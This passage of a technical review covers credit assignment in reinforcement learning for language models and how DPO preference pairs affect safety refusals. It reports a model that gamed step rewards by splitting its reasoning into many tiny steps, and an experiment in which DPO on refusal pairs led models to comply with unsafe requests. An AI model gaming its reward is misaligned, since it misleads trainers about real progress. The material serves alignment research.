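If only "18" affects the predicted reward in "The sum is 18 in total.", its weight would reach the limit of 4, and the other six tokens would get 0.5 each, so that the seven weights still average 1. The shared opening would still get a penalty, but only half of what GRPO would give it. A right answer with the opposite advantage cancels this penalty only if it puts the same weight on the opening. It may not, because the reward model's gradient depends on the entire response.

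The estimate is a linear approximation around the sampled text, so it may be inaccurate when one token replaces another, such as "17" replacing "18". The policy and the reward model must also use the same vocabulary.

### Gains, costs and controls

The next table compares the methods. Gains are percentage-point differences from GRPO, averaged over each paper's mathematics benchmarks unless otherwise noted.

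| Method | Credit on the correct opening of a failed rollout | Extra cost | Gain over GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPPO | 0.5 minus the group's mean, or zero if that is negative and the model is instruction-tuned | about 1.1 times the time per training step | +1.4 to +1.9 |
| SRPO | none | finding the error; same number of rollouts | best on 7 and 6 of 10 mixed benchmarks |
| DASH | small and positive if the rollout stated the right answer at some point, otherwise none before its first answer | checking stated answers | +0.5 to +4.1 |
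| OAR, blanking tokens | negative, more so on influential tokens | 4.2 times the update time per token | +1.9 to +2.4 |
| OAR, one gradient | negative, more so on influential tokens | 1.4 times the update time per token | +1.4 to +1.9 |
| CSCR | negative, slightly less so on sensitive tokens | scoring each rollout under two extra prompts | +2.1 and +4.7 |
| DATC | negative, between a quarter and four times GRPO's | 5.7 to 9.1 percent more GPU time | +0.9 to +12.2 on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval |

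The papers use different models and training data, so the table can't be used to rank the methods. The controls within each paper are stronger evidence about whether better credit assignment caused the gains.

Liu and colleagues tested two other ways to use step judgements. One mixed the average step score into the reward for the whole rollout, and the other gave failed rollouts a reward based on their share of correct steps. Neither separates the correct opening from the error, because every token in a rollout still gets the same advantage. The first did worse than GRPO on all three models, by 1.4 to 3.1 points. The second did worse on two and 0.2 points better on the third. *PRPO* (2026) likewise found that using the average step score as the reward usually did worse than GRPO on two recent competitions. These results suggest that step scores help more when used to divide a rollout than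 when added to its total reward.

VPPO's gains are modest. On the 8-billion-parameter model, more than two thirds of the average gain comes from one of eight benchmarks, where the score rose from 5.4 to 12.9 percent. VPPO also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so the main comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the split. The model's chance of solving a competition problem at least once in 128 attempts rose by 2.5 to 6.6 percentage points, which fits the idea that not penalizing good openings keeps more approaches available.

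Step credit alone doesn't explain DASH's gain. The method also gives partial reward to a failed rollout that had the right answer at some point. Lee and colleagues measured an average of 54.6 percent without that reward, compared with 57.5 for the full method and 57.0 for GRPO. Adding DASH to another version of GRPO raised the overall average by 1.3 points but lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 by 2.8 points.

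Random token weights brought no gain in the OAR experiments, so the benefit seems to depend on which tokens get more weight. But OAR is sensitive to its threshold. On MATH-500, it scored 78.1 percent with one threshold and 74.2 percent with another, while GRPO scored 75.8 percent. The evidence for CSCR's explanation is weaker, because raising the weight of sensitive tokens by up to 20 percent also improved on GRPO, though by less than lowering it did. Larger reductions made training collapse.

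In the most informative control, Hu and colleagues shuffled DATC's token weights within each response, which kept their spread but assigned them to the wrong tokens. On Qwen3 14B Base, the AlpacaEval win rate was 49.6 percent with the original weights, 37.4 with GRPO and 32.6 with shuffled weights. This is good evidence that it matters which tokens get which weights, at least for that model. On the instruction-tuned version, DATC's advantage on each of the three outside benchmarks was smaller than one standard deviation across training runs. The experiments tested general chat preferences, so they don't show whether the method finds errors in long calculations.

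### How step scores go wrong

A model can learn to exploit how a method counts steps. When Liu and colleagues rewarded everything before the first error, their model started splitting its reasoning into many small steps. A large step that contains a mistake counts as wrong from its beginning, but if the model splits it into several steps, the parts before the mistake count as correct and earn the reward.

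To discourage this, VPPO withholds the reward from the last part of the correct opening, and the part it cuts is as long as the question. This reduced the number of steps, but the method then treats some correct tokens as if they came after the error. If the correct opening is shorter than the question, it treats the whole opening this way. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the best length for the cut will vary.

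Step boundaries can also decide whether training works. *PRPO* places them according to the entropy of the model's predictions, and it reached 64.4 percent on MATH, compared with 61.2 for GRPO. Its score fell to 29.8 percent with segments of equal length and to 2.4 percent with random boundaries. The paper attributes the drop to segments that may contain both correct and incorrect reasoning, so any single reward is wrong for part of the segment. That can't be the whole reason, because GRPO treats the entire rollout as one segment and did not collapse. Badly placed boundaries probably interact with the way *PRPO* computes and normalizes its step rewards.

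Correct steps may also be useless. "34 is an even number" is true, but it doesn't help solve the pen problem. A method that rewards every correct step before the first error would still reward it, while a method that rewards changes in the chance of success would not.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that a step's advantage, the change it makes in the expected result, is a valid step reward. Maximizing advantages leads to the same best model as maximizing the original outcome reward, and the advantages can come from any model, not only a good one. Rewarding each step by the expected result after it can lead to a worse model. In the pen problem, for example, the chance of success after "34 dollars" is 0.8, so each harmless remark at that point would earn another 0.8.

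Step-level and dense rewards still need a source of scores. Human step labels take a lot of work, and Monte Carlo estimates take many completions. A learned judge spreads this work over many rollouts, but its errors enter training, and its accuracy may fall as the model's solutions change.

### Do outcomes require much more data?

Jia and colleagues argue that outcome supervision may not be much harder in principle. Their method takes solutions with only a total reward and fits a reward for each step so that the step rewards add up to the totals. An existing algorithm can then learn from the fitted rewards. Leaving out constants and a term for the range of possible reward functions, the error in estimating a model's expected reward is at most about

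H^(3/2) · √(C/n)

Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of solutions, and C measures coverage as the largest ratio between how often the evaluated model takes a given step in a given state and how often that step appears in the data. Process supervision also needs good coverage, so Jia and colleagues conclude that any large gap in practice probably comes from the algorithms. The factor H^(3/2) still matters, because if the number of steps doubles, this bound requires eight times as many solutions for the same error.

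The result is less reassuring for language models, because it is most useful when many solutions pass through the same state, as when a robot can reach one place by several routes. A language model's state is the whole text so far, so solutions hardly ever share a state once their wording differs. Jia and colleagues concede that at the token level, covering every state essentially means covering whole answers. If training makes each token of a 100-token answer 1.1 times as likely, the whole answer becomes almost 14,000 times as likely. C is at least that large, so the bound guarantees little for either kind of supervision.

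However, Liu and colleagues prove that learning from VPPO's rewards can take far fewer samples than learning from outcomes in a simple tree of reasoning steps where correct paths are rare. For a tree H steps deep, learning from outcomes takes at least about 2^H/H samples, while VPPO's rewards need at most about H. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about 52,000 samples versus 20 when H is 20.

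The two theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about the data. Jia and colleagues assume that the data already cover the steps a good solution needs, while in the tree the model must first find a correct path. Step rewards should therefore help most on problems the model almost never solves, provided the judge can recognize correct steps in them. Once the model succeeds regularly, training with outcome rewards can already compare right and wrong rollouts, so an unreliable step judge adds less.

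## What follows for refusals?

Preference training can strengthen refusals when each pair compares refusing with complying. When both answers refuse, DPO can only teach the model to prefer one wording over another. In one experiment, training on such pairs made two models much more likely to comply with unsafe requests.

### A refusal that turns into compliance

Suppose the preferred answer to an unsafe request is "I can't help with that." and the rejected answer is "I can't help with that, but here is a rough outline", followed by the outline. Under standard DPO, the gradients on the shared words cancel. The answers first differ where one has a full stop and the other a comma, so DPO makes the full stop more likely and the comma less likely. It also makes every later token of the rejected answer less likely.

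When both answers open with the same refusal and the rejected one then complies, the pair teaches the model to continue a refusal but not to start one. Suppose the model opens with this refusal 60 percent of the time and otherwise complies at once. If it keeps refusing after 70 percent of those openings, its overall refusal rate is 42 percent. If training raises the 70 percent to 95, the overall rate becomes 57 percent. The overall rate can't exceed 60 percent unless the opening becomes more likely, and the pair doesn't directly train that. Training it directly requires pairs in which the rejected answer complies from its first word.

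Penalizing the comma is also a poor choice, because something useful can follow it, such as "but I can explain the legal risks". If both answers were identical through "but", DPO would compare "I can explain" with "here is" and would not penalize the comma.

Losses that weight the two answers differently do change the probability of their shared opening. If the refusal has 10 tokens and the rejected answer has 100, SimPO's division by length gives each shared token a net weight of 1/10 − 1/100 = 0.09. That is nine tenths of the weight on a token that only the refusal contains. Here the side effect strengthens refusals, but it could also make the model refuse harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal.

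### Two refusals

*Unintentional Unalignment* gives an example of the second case. The prompt asks for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. Before DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced two refusals. The preferred one begins "I cannot write an email" and the rejected one "I can't help you", and both end by asking whether the user needs other help. After DPO, the model wrote the email.

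Both answers begin with "I", but the next word is "cannot" in one and "can't" in the other, a difference that has nothing to do with safety. Both end with the same question, but it follows different sentences, so the gradients from its tokens don't cancel exactly. Neither answer complies, so no term in the loss directly penalizes a rise in compliance.

Suppose that after "I" the model gives "cannot" a probability of 0.5, "can't" 0.4 and "would" (as in "I would be happy to help") 0.1, and that we train it to prefer "cannot" over "can't". If training could adjust the three logits separately, a step of size 1 would lower the probability of "would" to 0.06, making refusal more likely overall. But training also changes the hidden state. Because "cannot" and "can't" both express refusal, that change could make "would" more likely, just as "Yes" became more likely when researchers trained models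 to prefer "No" over "Never".

### The SORRY-Bench experiment

*Unintentional Unalignment* tests what such pairs do to a model's refusals. The researchers took unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests that a model should refuse, and sampled two answers to each from the model they were about to train. A judge model labeled each answer as a refusal or not. A refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal. If both answers were refusals or neither was, the reward model PairRM chose between them. They trained on 85 percent of the data and held out the rest.

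Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct already refused most of the prompts, so in more than 70 percent of the pairs both answers were refusals. On the training prompts, DPO lowered the refusal rate from 80.5 to 54.8 percent in Gemma and from 74.4 to 33.4 percent in Llama. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. The training data contained nothing meant to make the models more helpful, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness doesn't explain the drops.

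PairRM's preferences don't explain it either, because breaking the ties at random led to similar results. The researchers also trained separately on the pairs with two refusals and the pairs with two non-refusals, and refusal rates dropped in both cases.

The drop in refusals after training on pairs of non-refusals is harder to explain, because the preferred answers lost probability there too, and that probability could have gone to refusals. The theory predicts that similar answers lose probability, but, as the paper acknowledges, it doesn't reliably predict which other answers gain it.

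### Three remedies

The researchers compared three changes to training. One added a likelihood term to the loss. Another replaced the models' own answers with "gold" answers from SORRY-Bench, which a varied set of models had written and human raters had labeled. The third kept only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores, meaning the pairs whose two answers had the least similar representations in the model.

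| Training | Change in log π(y+), Gemma | Change in log π(y+), Llama | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | large drop |
| DPO with a likelihood term | +20.2 | +28.6 | no drop |
| DPO on gold answers | +54.6 | +24.9 | no drop |
| DPO on the filtered 5 percent | −45.7 | −27.7 | larger rise than with the likelihood term |

A fall of 59.2 in log-probability makes an answer about 10²⁶ times less likely, so the model will almost never give that exact refusal. This does no harm if it gives other refusals instead. With filtered data, the preferred answers also became much less likely, yet the models refused more often. The probability of the preferred answers is therefore a poor predictor of whether a model will refuse.

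Filtering probably worked because it increased the proportion of pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer. Pairs with two answers of the same type tended to have higher CHES scores, so the filter removed many of them. The judge had already labeled every answer in this experiment, so the researchers could have dropped same-type pairs without computing a score. Comparing the two filters would show how much the hidden states help beyond the labels.

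The experiment covers two models with 2 and 8 billion parameters, one benchmark and only unsafe prompts. Developers normally mix in harmless requests, which may change where the lost probability goes. The researchers don't claim the effect is universal, and they point out that DPO has worked well in many other models.

### How often do pairs compare safe with unsafe?

Same-type pairs are common in public safety data. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to label answers as safe or unsafe in two widely used preference datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Their figures imply that both answers are safe in about 85 percent of HH-RLHF pairs and both are unsafe in about 82 percent of PKU-SafeRLHF pairs. Only 12 percent of the 92,840 pairs had a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one. These figures don't show how many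 pairs have nearly identical answers, because two safe answers can be very different and neither has to be a refusal.

Training on the remaining 12 percent worked much better than training on pairs of refusals. Kumar and colleagues started from models whose built-in safety training others had removed. Standard DPO lowered Llama 3 8B's share of harmful answers, averaged over three benchmarks, from 92 to 22 percent. The three models they trained with DPO also rarely refused harmless requests that look unsafe, wrongly refusing between 0 and 1.6 percent of those in XSTest. The contrast with the SORRY-Bench experiment fits the idea that pairs should differ in kind, but the two experiments also used different starting models, prompts and answers.

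Larger models may not be safer from such failures. In single runs on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, standard DPO left a greater number of harmful answers in larger models. Kumar and colleagues didn't test any model above 9 billion parameters.

### Where along the answer does training act?

Even with suitable pairs, training may mostly change how an answer starts. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 and Gemma chat models with their base versions, which had no safety training. On harmful answers to 330 unsafe requests, the chat models' next-token predictions differed from those of the base models far more at the first few tokens than at later ones.

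Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1 percent of its answers to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the requests, but to only 2 to 16 percent when the researchers made it start with a refusal phrase. It had evidently learned in pretraining how to continue a refusal, so safety training needed to teach it little more than the opening.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain this by the size of the gradients. Once a refusal has begun, the base model already gives the tokens that follow a high probability, so their gradients are small. They prove that if these probabilities are close to 1, the later tokens contribute almost nothing to the first update, in both supervised training and DPO.

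In their measurements on two Llama base models, however, the later probabilities settled nearer 0.5 than 1. At 0.5, the push on the logits is still half its maximum, so the later tokens get a weaker but substantial signal.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) makes the broader claim that supervised training, reinforcement learning and DPO all concentrate their gradients on early positions. For DPO, this depends on the pair of answers. If both open with the same refusal, the direct gradient on those early tokens is zero.

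In two comparisons of DPO models with their starting models, both on general preferences, the largest changes were near the beginning of the answer. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports this for three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. *Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi and colleagues), which studies truncated answers, reports the same pattern.

Kumar and colleagues took 200 unsafe rejected answers that the models had not trained on and compared each token's log-probability before and after DPO. Standard DPO had changed much more than the opening of these answers. Between positions 20 and 100, it had lowered the log-probability by an average of 3.3 per token, which makes a typical token about 27 times less likely.

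These results are compatible because reinforcement learning and DPO train on different answers. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it seldom produces a harmful answer to learn from. DPO includes the whole rejected answer in every update. The push on a rejected token grows as the token's probability falls, from 1 at a probability of 0.5 to 1.96 at 0.02, although the factor c shrinks as the margin widens. A gradient calculation for the first step captures neither change.

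Kumar and colleagues got deeper changes without token weights. They sorted the pairs from easy to hard, trained in three stages and updated the reference model between stages. This raised the average suppression at positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0 and cut the average rate of harmful answers across three models from 23.5 to 9.9 percent. Updating the reference resets every margin to zero, so c returns to one half and the training signal recovers.

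### Can token weights make refusals deeper?

Weighting early tokens more heavily could make refusals shallower. Shao and colleagues multiply the log-ratio at position t by γᵗ, with γ slightly below 1. The weights are the same in both answers, so the terms for a shared refusal opening still cancel. But if an answer refuses for 40 tokens before it starts to comply, γ = 0.98 gives the first compliant token less than half its normal weight. They report gains over DPO of 5.9 to 8.8 points on AlpacaEval 2, which tests general chat and not this case.

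In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) designed token weights specifically for refusals. They argue that DPO stops strengthening a refusal once the margin is wide, even if the refusal is still not very likely. Their method, W-DOOR, trains the model to imitate refusals and uses a separate term to lower the probability of harmful answers. In some training examples, the refusal comes after the start of a harmful answer, so that the model learns to correct itself midway.

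The weight of each refusal token is

(π* / π_ref)^(1/τ)

where π* is the token's probability under a model with better safety behavior, such as one trained with DPO, and τ controls how uneven the weights are. If "Sorry" has a probability of 0.6 under that model and 0.2 under the reference model, its weight at τ = 1 is 3. A later token with a probability of 0.95 under both has a weight of 1.

W-DOOR can strengthen a refusal opening that DPO leaves unchanged. Suppose the refusal and the harmful answer both begin "I can't help with that". Under the loss as printed, the imitation term pushes each opening token up by its weight, and at the first step the other term pushes it down by 1. With a weight of 1 the two cancel, as in DPO, but with a weight of 3 the net push is +2.

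The weights can also carry over DPO's mistakes. If DPO has trained on pairs of refusals and lowered the probability of "cannot" from 0.5 to 0.1, the weight of "cannot" at τ = 1 is only 0.2. W-DOOR would then give the least weight to the word the model needs to relearn.

In tests on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, Zhao and colleagues found that the weights made refusals more robust. They also trained on harmless requests to preserve the models' usefulness and checked for over-refusal with XSTest. Because the weights favor words such as "Sorry", they might make refusals depend even more on a few phrases. The examples with a refusal midway through an answer help counteract this.

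In 2024, Qi and colleagues used similar examples, without token weights, to train refusals. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 unsafe requests mixed with harmless ones. Half the time, the refusal started after 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. The model then differed from its base version at later positions too, but it became slightly less useful, with its win rate on AlpacaEval falling from 51.8 to 49.5 percent.

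They also used position-dependent weights to protect existing refusals while a model learns an unrelated task. Their loss strongly limits changes to the first five tokens and weakly limits changes to the rest. After ordinary fine-tuning on dialogue summaries, Llama 2 7B Chat's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5 to 23.4 percent. With the limits, it rose to 3.2 percent, and the summaries scored almost as well. A Gemma model's rate barely changed under either method, so the benefit depends on the model.

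Weighting tokens by comparing the two texts is risky when both answers refuse, because the comparison shows where they differ but not whether the difference matters. TD-DPO, which Lai and colleagues tested on sycophancy, gives extra weight to changed tokens in the rejected answer. In the pyramid-scheme pair, that would increase the penalty on "can't", although the word is a good way to refuse.

Gradient comparison looks more promising here. GAW-PO (Dutulescu et al.) should reduce the penalty more for the words of a rejected refusal, which resemble the preferred behavior, than for those of a compliant answer. However, the paper's main benchmarks don't measure refusals.

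### Refusals that follow written reasoning

A model that reasons before it answers may decide whether to refuse long before the first word of its reply. *ShallowDefend* (2026) studies a system in which the model writes an assessment of the request, commits to a decision and then replies. The paper compares versions with and without safety training and finds differences throughout the assessment, which peak near the decision and fade afterwards. In this system, safety training therefore no longer acts mainly at the start of the output.

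For DPO, the best pair in such a system would share the whole assessment and differ at the decision. The assessment would cancel like any other shared prefix, and the signal would start at the token that determines the reply. If the two assessments were worded differently, the problem of the two refusals would return, because DPO would also reward and penalize wording that had no effect on the decision. But if the shared assessment's reasoning is wrong, DPO can't directly correct it, and the model learns only to reach a better decision after the same bad reasoning.
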